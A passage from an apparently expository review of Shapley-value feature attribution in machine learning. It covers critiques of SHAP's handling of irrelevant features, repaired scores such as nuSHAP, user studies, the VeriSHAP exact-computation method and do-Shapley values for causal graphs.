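The input to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees that output, but fixing x2 at 1 does not, so only feature 1 is relevant. The coalition values are 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1, 1.25 with feature 2, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are

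φ(1) = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ(2) = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The relevant feature gets zero and the irrelevant one gets all the credit. (The paper treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as equal, which would make feature 2 sufficient as well. The example works with any smaller tolerance.)

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists this reversal among several kinds of conflict. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the examples to continuous models.

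Some examples depend on treating class labels as quantities. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a four-feature classifier with classes 0, 1, 4 and 8. The input belongs to class 1, which requires only that features 1 and 2 both equal 1. Those features have Shapley values of 0, while the irrelevant features 3 and 4 have values of −0.042 and −0.208. If the analyst instead explains whether the class is 1, the values become 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, and the conflict disappears. This change cannot remove the conflicts in true-or-false functions.

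One reply is that relevance depends on which features guarantee the output, while Shapley values measure how the expected output changes as features become known. For example, if a model outputs 1 when either of two inputs is 1, and the input being explained is (1, 0), the first input guarantees the result, so the second is irrelevant. But when the first is unknown, learning that the second is 0 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, which gives the second a Shapley value of −1/8. The critics define "misleading" as disagreeing with relevance, so they cannot use their proofs to show that relevance is the right standard.

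Despite the reply, the zero in the table will still mislead anyone who takes it to mean that feature 1 played no part. The feature raises the expected output by 0.25 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added second, and the two effects cancel in the average.

### Repairing the scores

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argued that the conflicts arise because Shapley values count coalitions they should not. Létoffé and colleagues later kept Shapley's formula and every coalition but changed the value function. In their main version, v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the table above, v is 1 for {1} and {1, 2} and 0 for the other coalitions, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

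With the repaired scores, features are like the parties in Serrano's parliament, and a sufficient set is like a majority. A feature scores above zero if it is relevant and zero otherwise. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a decision tree whose minimal sufficient sets for one input are {1, 4} and {3, 4}. The repaired scores are 2/3 for feature 4, 1/6 each for features 1 and 3, and 0 for feature 2, the same division as for the beetle's wings.

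The scores in this version are never negative and always sum to 1, so they no longer show which features raised a prediction or by how much. They also depend on every possible input, however unlikely, because a single exception makes a set of features insufficient.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that the repaired scores are NP-hard to compute exactly for deterministic, decomposable circuits, where ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. They give a polynomial-time method for models written out as complete tables, but a table for n yes-or-no features has 2^n rows.

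A version that needs less computation defines v(S) as the share of inputs matching S that get the same prediction. It requires only a small change to the SHAP software. On six decision trees from the earlier counterexamples, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified software never did. But this version explains a true-or-false function, so the kind of conflict proved in 2023 can still occur.

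The program nuSHAP estimates the main version by permutation sampling. It treats a set of features as sufficient if all sampled rows that match the input on those features have the same prediction. Checking one set takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. The guarantee covers only the sample, so a set can look sufficient because the sample contains no exception.

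Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they share no features.

| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Insurance customers (coil2000) | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
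| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests, but the comparison assumes that nuSHAP's definition is correct. The comparison does show that the choice of definition can matter a great deal in practice. The running times may also make nuSHAP look faster than it is, because it reused samples that SHAP had already drawn.

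Willot (2026), in *Building a Bridge Between the Shapley Value, Prime Implicants and Counterfactual Explanations*, studies when such logical explanations can define a game. The paper also computes upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values as a program finds more explanations.

### Do the scores help people decide?

Researchers cannot tell from definitions whether explanations are useful, so they have also tested the explanations on people. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

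The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, also compared the definitions. Participants reviewed cases from five datasets, including real financial transactions, and decided whether each was risky. They always saw the model's score, and in most reviews they also saw a bar chart of Shapley values and a short text based on it. The researchers varied the type of Shapley value at random and did not tell participants which type they were seeing.

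The table shows odds ratios for five of the eight types. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across participants.

| Type of Shapley value | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
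| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

The largest gain in accuracy, 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23, so a moderate benefit remains possible. People's confidence clearly increased with conditional values and the mean baseline, but not clearly with marginal values. Common technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people found clear. People were less confident when the scores were concentrated on a few features.

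The scores came from trained explainer networks, not exact calculations. For conditional values, the explainer matched a long KernelSHAP run on the most important feature only 63% of the time, so the conditional result is weak evidence about exact values. For most other types, they matched 80% to 90% of the time.

The task was to judge the cases rather than predict the model's output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's student experiment, which found an apparent improvement, had measured understanding of the model. Both results could be right, because an analyst can know which features raised a risk score without knowing whether the transaction is fraudulent.

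## 2025 to 2026: exact values without listing every coalition

Computing exact Shapley values for an ordinary neural network has usually required evaluating every coalition. Two methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid most of these evaluations in favorable cases by dividing the coalitions into blocks. If every coalition in a block has the same value, or a feature adds the same amount to each of them, one calculation covers the whole block, and a short formula gives the block's total Shapley weight.

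For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues' VeriSHAP algorithm finds the blocks by computing bounds on the network's output. For do-Shapley values, which explain a real-world outcome through the effects of interventions, the causal graph shows which coalitions must have the same value. In the worst case, the number of blocks still grows exponentially with both methods.

### The weight of a block

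To score feature i, VeriSHAP uses blocks that include certain features, exclude certain others and leave the rest free. Suppose a block fixes s features, of which it includes r and excludes s − r. Its weight, meaning the sum of the Shapley weights of all its coalitions, is

1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)]

Boetius and colleagues prove this with an integral, but random orders give a shorter proof. A coalition's Shapley weight is the probability that exactly its members come before feature i in a random order. The block's weight is therefore the probability that its r included features come before i and its s − r excluded features come after. Only the relative order of these s + 1 features matters. Of their (s + 1)! orders, r! × (s − r)! satisfy the condition, and dividing the second number by the first gives the formula above.

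A block's weight does not depend on the number of free features. With 60 features, a block that includes one feature and excludes another contains 2^57 coalitions, and its weight is 1/6.

VeriSHAP calculates a lower and an upper limit on feature i's marginal contribution within each block. Weighting these limits and adding them up gives bounds on the Shapley value:

sum of (weight × lower limit) ≤ φ(i) ≤ sum of (weight × upper limit)

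If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits a block in two by including one more feature in one half and excluding it from the other.

### Limits on a network's output

The limits come from neural network verification methods, which prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. VeriSHAP turns a block into a range by giving each feature a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 means the feature's actual value, 0 means its replacement, and anything between is a mixture. Free features can have any mask. The mixtures do not correspond to real coalitions, but allowing them can only widen the limits, so the limits remain valid. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that the mixtures widened the limits very little.

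The simplest technique, interval propagation, computes the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, layer by layer. In the three-feature network, f = max(0, a1 + a2 + a3) with a = (2, 1, −2), the sum without feature 1 lies between −2 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. With feature 1, the sum and the output both lie between 0 and 3. The contribution of feature 1 therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. These limits are too wide because each subtraction uses outputs from different coalitions of the other features.

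Linear propagation bounds each rectifier above and below with straight lines to track how the output depends on the free features. Let t be the total from features 2 and 3, which lies between −2 and 1.

- With feature 1, the total is t + 2. It is never negative, so the output is exactly t + 2.
- Without feature 1, the output is max(0, t). It is at least t and at most (t + 2)/3, the line that joins its values at t = −2 and t = 1.

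The contribution is therefore at most (t + 2) − t = 2. It is at least (t + 2) − (t + 2)/3 = 2(t + 2)/3, which is never below 0. A single block containing every coalition has weight 1, so the first bounds on feature 1's Shapley value are [0, 2].

Splitting on feature 3 gives two blocks.

| Block | Coalitions | Weight | Contribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 excluded | none, {2} | 1/2 | exactly 2 |
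| Feature 3 included | {3}, {2, 3} | 1/2 | between 0 and 1 |

The new bounds are ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 and ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, on either side of the exact value of 1.333. The first block is already exact, because the total is never negative there and so the rectifier has no effect. Splitting the second block on feature 2 gives a contribution of 0 with weight 1/6 and a contribution of 1 with weight 1/3. The sum is now 1 + 0 + 1/3 = 1.333, from three blocks instead of four coalitions. In a larger network, a block like the first one could cover billions of coalitions.

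The order of the splits affects the bounds, and starting with feature 2 would have given [0.5, 2]. VeriSHAP estimates how steeply the contribution could change with each free feature's mask and splits on the feature with the steepest estimate. Here that is feature 3, which can change the total by 2, while feature 2 can change it by only 1. The algorithm chooses the block with the largest product of its weight and the gap between its limits.

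If splitting continues long enough, every block contains a single coalition and the bounds meet at the exact value. Stopping earlier still gives bounds guaranteed to contain it. For a linear model, feature i adds the same amount to every coalition, so linear propagation gives the exact value from the first block.

Scoring each feature separately would repeat much of the work, so the published algorithm divides all 2^n coalitions into blocks once, bounds v(S) within each block, and derives bounds for every feature from the same blocks. However, a block now needs a constant value, which is a stricter condition than a constant contribution. If a linear model uses every feature, its value generally changes whenever a free feature joins, so the shared version no longer guarantees an exact answer from the first block. In the three-feature network, its first bounds on feature 1 would be [−3, 3]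 instead of [0, 2].

Constant values do occur when rectifiers stay off. In the same network, every coalition with feature 3 but without feature 1 has a negative total, so its value is 0 whether or not feature 2 is present.

### An image with 64 patches

Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a handwritten 2 into an 8 × 8 grid and explained a convolutional network's score for the digit 4. Sixty-four patches have more than 10^19 coalitions, but VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds on one GPU. After 25 seconds, its bounds on the values were tight enough to show the attribution pattern.

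This was possible because the network's output stayed constant across many coalitions. Every block that the algorithm finished had a constant value, and none had to be split down to a single coalition. The baseline probably helped, because the test replaced absent pixels with zero, which normally means black. Much of a digit image is already black, and removing a black patch changes nothing in the input.

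The run took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits each, for a total of at most about 2.1 million splits, roughly the number of coalitions of 21 features. It may therefore have been fast because few patches contained any of the digit, and an image without a plain background could take much longer.

### Tables with 16 to 60 features

A more demanding test compared VeriSHAP with the SHAP software's exact method, which lists every coalition, on marginal Shapley values for tabular data. Each v(S) was an average over 100 background inputs, and VeriSHAP averaged its bounds over the same inputs. The table gives median times in seconds for ten predictions per dataset. "Within 10%" means each exact score differs from the midpoint of its bounds by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of GPU memory or reached the 600-second limit.

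| Dataset | Features | Listing every coalition | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
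| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 25 features, or 2^25 coalitions. Its advantage over enumeration is less clear than the dashes suggest, because the SHAP software ran out of memory rather than time. Enumeration took 9 seconds for 20 features, and 25 features have 32 times as many coalitions, so a program that processed them in batches might need about five minutes, which is close to VeriSHAP's time. This comparison is rough because the networks differed in size.

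The bounds are a clearer advance, since the sonar data has 2^60 coalitions, too many to enumerate. But a margin of 10% of the output can be large compared with a single score. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would get less than 2%, so these bounds might not show whether a typical feature raised or lowered the prediction. In a separate run on one sonar prediction, VeriSHAP reduced the margin to 1.13% in 400 seconds.

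VeriSHAP could not find tight bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. The number of units does not explain these failures. VeriSHAP failed on the lung cancer network, which had two hidden layers of 4 units each, but reached the 10% margin in 13 seconds on the sonar network, which had two layers of 32.

Boetius and colleagues found the same thing when they varied the size of the mushroom network from 1 hidden unit to 32,768. The running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. Most of these networks classified the mushrooms perfectly, so they probably computed similar functions and needed similar splits. The number of splits seems to depend on how complicated the function is. The width of the first bounds is an early sign of this, since it was strongly correlated with the number of blocks needed to reach the 10% margin (r = 0.956 on logarithmic scales).

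Networks without rectifiers are harder because their units follow curves that straight lines cannot match exactly. The standard mushroom network, with eight rectifiers, took 25 seconds. Replacing the rectifiers with Swish, a smooth alternative, increased the time to 70 seconds, and using tanh, an S-shaped function, increased it to 670 seconds. Bounds within 1% took only 35 seconds with Swish and 37 with tanh. A larger network with rectifiers and connections that skip layers took 199 seconds for exact values.

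The best settings also depend on whether the analyst wants exact values or quick bounds. For one prediction on the car data, splitting the blocks with the smallest weighted gaps first cut the time to exact values from 315 seconds to 190, but raised the time to reach the 10% margin from 52 seconds to 190. Interval propagation was usually the fastest way to exact values because each step is simple. But on the sonar data it left a margin of 28.77% after 400 seconds, compared with 1.13% for a method that combines intervals with linear bounds.

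### Checking the estimators against exact values

Exact values for networks with more than 20 features let researchers test sampling methods on harder problems. Boetius and colleagues gave KernelSHAP and Tree MSR as many samples as their GPU could hold. Neither matched VeriSHAP's accuracy on the mushroom, credit default or car data.

Each estimator was run 100 times to measure how much its estimates varied. For KernelSHAP on the mushroom data, the 100 runs took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP computed the exact answer in 25. A single KernelSHAP run took about 3.5 seconds, and Covert and Lee's method can estimate the error by comparing batches within that run. Sampling is therefore still faster when a small error is acceptable.

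They then used the exact values to rank the estimators, with each absent feature set to its average. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. Tree MSR did well on some datasets and poorly on others. This qualifies its strong results in the tests by Witter and colleagues, which used random forests for the largest problems. A simpler version of Tree MSR that fits a linear model instead of trees was about as accurate as Leverage SHAP.

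These networks are still small. The tabular ones had at most three hidden layers of 64 units, so the ranking may not hold for the much larger models that people often want to explain.

### Interventions that cannot change the outcome

A causal graph can reveal blocks without any bounds. Suppose the season affects the temperature, the temperature affects the number of visitors to a beach, and the number of visitors affects ice cream sales, with no other arrows. If someone fixes the number of visitors, also setting the season or the temperature cannot change the expected sales, because both affect sales only through the number of visitors.

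In this chain, the expected outcome v(S) depends only on the last variable in S, so the eight coalitions form four classes. The table uses invented values for one day, measured as sales above the average. The last three columns give the weight of each class's value in each variable's score.

| Last variable set | Coalitions | v(S) | Season | Temperature | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
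| season | 1 | 12 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| temperature | 2 | 30 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| visitors | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Season gets 12/3 = 4, temperature gets 30/2 − 12/6 = 13, and visitors get 24 − 30/2 − 12/6 = 7. The three scores sum to 24, as the efficiency property requires. Calculating them takes four evaluations instead of eight.

A chain of d variables has d + 1 classes, one for each variable and one for the empty coalition, so 20 variables need 21 evaluations instead of 1,048,576. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* gives the minimum as d, which leaves out the empty coalition. At the other extreme, if every variable has its own arrow to the outcome, nothing can block that arrow, and all 2^d coalitions may have different values.

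That extreme is common when the outcome is a model's prediction, because a model usually takes every feature directly as an input. The shortcut then saves no computation unless the graph also contains variables that affect the prediction only through the model's inputs.

### One causal model for every intervention

Even with fewer coalitions, an analyst still needs to calculate each v(S) from observational data. Jung and colleagues start with an estimand, a formula that expresses the effect of an intervention in terms of observable quantities. Different coalitions can need different formulas, each with its own fitted models, which is impractical for a large graph.

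In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model. They assume the causal graph is known and fit a function for each variable so that the model reproduces the observed data. To estimate v(S), they fix the variables in S, generate the others from their causes and average the simulated outcomes.

If the effect is identifiable, every model with the right graph and distribution gives the same answer, even if its fitted functions differ from the real ones.

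In practice the fit is never perfect. On 30 synthetic datasets, models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a simple linear model did poorly. Errors can also build up as the simulation passes from causes to effects. This approach has no guarantee that one correct part can make up for errors in another, unlike Jung and colleagues' combined estimator.

The scores explain the expected outcome, which may differ from what happened. Suppose ice cream sales on the day were 20 above average, but the expected figure with all three variables set was 24. Parafita and colleagues prove that the difference of −4 can be assigned to random influences on sales without changing the other scores. This requires that the random influences are added to the effect of the direct causes and that the outcome shares no hidden cause with the other variables.

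To save computation, the program reduces each coalition before evaluating it. It goes through the members from the latest in the causal order to the earliest and drops any member whose paths to the outcome all pass through a later member. It then looks for the reduced coalition in a cache of earlier results and runs the simulation only if it isn't there.

The savings depend on how dense the graph is. In random graphs with 20 variables, where each possible arrow was present with probability 0.1, only about 10% of coalitions needed their own evaluation. The share was higher in denser graphs. In a test with 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders, the calculation took 26 minutes without a cache, 25 with an ordinary cache and 21 with reduced coalitions. Most of the sampled coalitions were new, so there was little to reuse.

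### Finding each class once

A cache avoids repeated evaluations, but the program still has to go through the coalitions to find which ones match. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, from an overlapping group of researchers, removes this step by moving directly from class to class.

The smallest coalition in each class, called the basis, contains only variables that can reach the outcome without passing through another member. The largest, called the closure, also contains every variable that the basis blocks. Every coalition between the two has the same value. In the beach example, the class for temperature has {temperature} as its basis and {season, temperature} as its closure.

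The algorithm starts with the closure that contains all the variables and repeats three steps:

1. Find the basis of the current closure by following the arrows of the graph.
2. Evaluate v for this class.
3. Remove one member of the basis. What remains is always the closure of another class. Do this for each member of the basis in turn.

In the beach example, the basis of the full set is {visitors}. Removing visitors leaves season and temperature, whose basis is {temperature}. Removing temperature leaves season, and removing season leaves the empty set, so the algorithm finds all four classes without trying any other coalition. The same steps provably reach every class in any graph without feedback loops. With r classes, d variables and e arrows, the running time is proportional to r × (d + e + the time for one evaluation).

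The fractions in the table above follow from VeriSHAP's block formula. A variable in the basis changes the outcome to the class's value if the other basis members come before it and everything outside the closure comes after. For temperature, this only requires visitors to come later, which has probability 1/2. A variable outside the closure replaces the class's value, so its weight is negative. A variable inside the closure but outside the basis has zero weight because adding it changes nothing.

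Nobody knows r before running the algorithm, and it may be too large for the available computing time. The paper's alternative, boundary sampling, uses a fixed budget of m evaluations. It starts by finding the class of one random coalition of each size. It then repeatedly draws a class, favoring those with large weights, evaluates it and adds its neighbors to the list of candidates. A class's neighbors are those reached by removing a member of its basis or adding a variable from outside its closure.

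Every evaluation therefore covers a new class. If the program runs out of candidates, it has found all r classes and can calculate the exact scores. If it runs out of budget first, it has the value of every coalition in the classes it has found. It can then sample many of those coalitions without further evaluations and pass the samples to Leverage SHAP or Regression MSR.

### Which effects the data can determine

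None of this helps if observational data cannot determine v(S). Suppose a hidden variable U sets X equal to itself, and consider two possible rules for the outcome:

Y = X − U + noise

Y = noise

Without an intervention, X always equals U, so the first rule also reduces to Y = noise and both rules produce the same data. If U and the noise average zero, setting X to 1 raises the average of Y to 1 under the first rule but leaves it at 0 under the second, so the effect of X is not identifiable from data collected without an intervention.

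A do-Shapley calculation combines many interventions, and one unidentifiable effect can invalidate it. Parafita and colleagues had suggested checking each new coalition as it came up, so a problem could appear after hours of work. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* proves that d checks are enough, one for each variable, because all the coalition values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each variable by itself is identifiable.

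The proof starts from a coalition whose effect the data cannot determine. The graph must then contain a particular pattern of hidden common causes, and the same pattern makes it impossible to determine the effect of at least one single variable, either in the coalition or blocked by it. With 20 variables, an analyst can therefore run 20 checks before training a causal model, instead of up to a million.

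Jung and colleagues' earlier condition could reject a graph whose effects were identifiable. A graph passes the new test if and only if its effects are identifiable, provided the analyst assumes nothing about the form of the causal relationships. If a graph fails, stronger assumptions, such as linear effects, might still make the calculation possible.

### Results on 156 datasets

The number of classes was often far below 2^d in graphs for 156 tabular datasets from TALENT, a machine-learning benchmark. The researchers then compared boundary sampling with ordinary sampling on datasets small enough to evaluate every coalition. The table shows the median squared error relative to the exact scores.

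| Budget as a share of r | Leverage SHAP | Leverage SHAP with boundary sampling | Regression MSR | Regression MSR with boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0082 | 0.0098 | 0.0079 | 0.00038 |
| 50% | 0.0019 | 0.0048 | 0.00088 | 0.000011 |
| 75% | 0.00048 | 0.00099 | 0.00014 | 0.0000006 |
| 100% | 0.00024 | almost 0 | 0.0000044 | almost 0 |

Once the budget reached r, the median error of both new versions fell to rounding error. Below r, boundary sampling greatly improved Regression MSR but slightly increased the median error of Leverage SHAP. The average errors, which a few difficult cases dominate, improved less than the medians. At half the budget, the average error of Regression MSR fell from 0.14 to 0.025. The new versions also took longer to run with the same number of evaluations because they have to explore the graph.

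No true causal graphs exist for these datasets, so the researchers learned a graph from each dataset with a search algorithm, fitted a causal model to it and treated the result as the truth. This tests whether the scores are calculated correctly but does not show that they describe real causes. In the graph learned from Brazilian housing data, for example, a home's rent, property tax and fire insurance are causes of its floor area.
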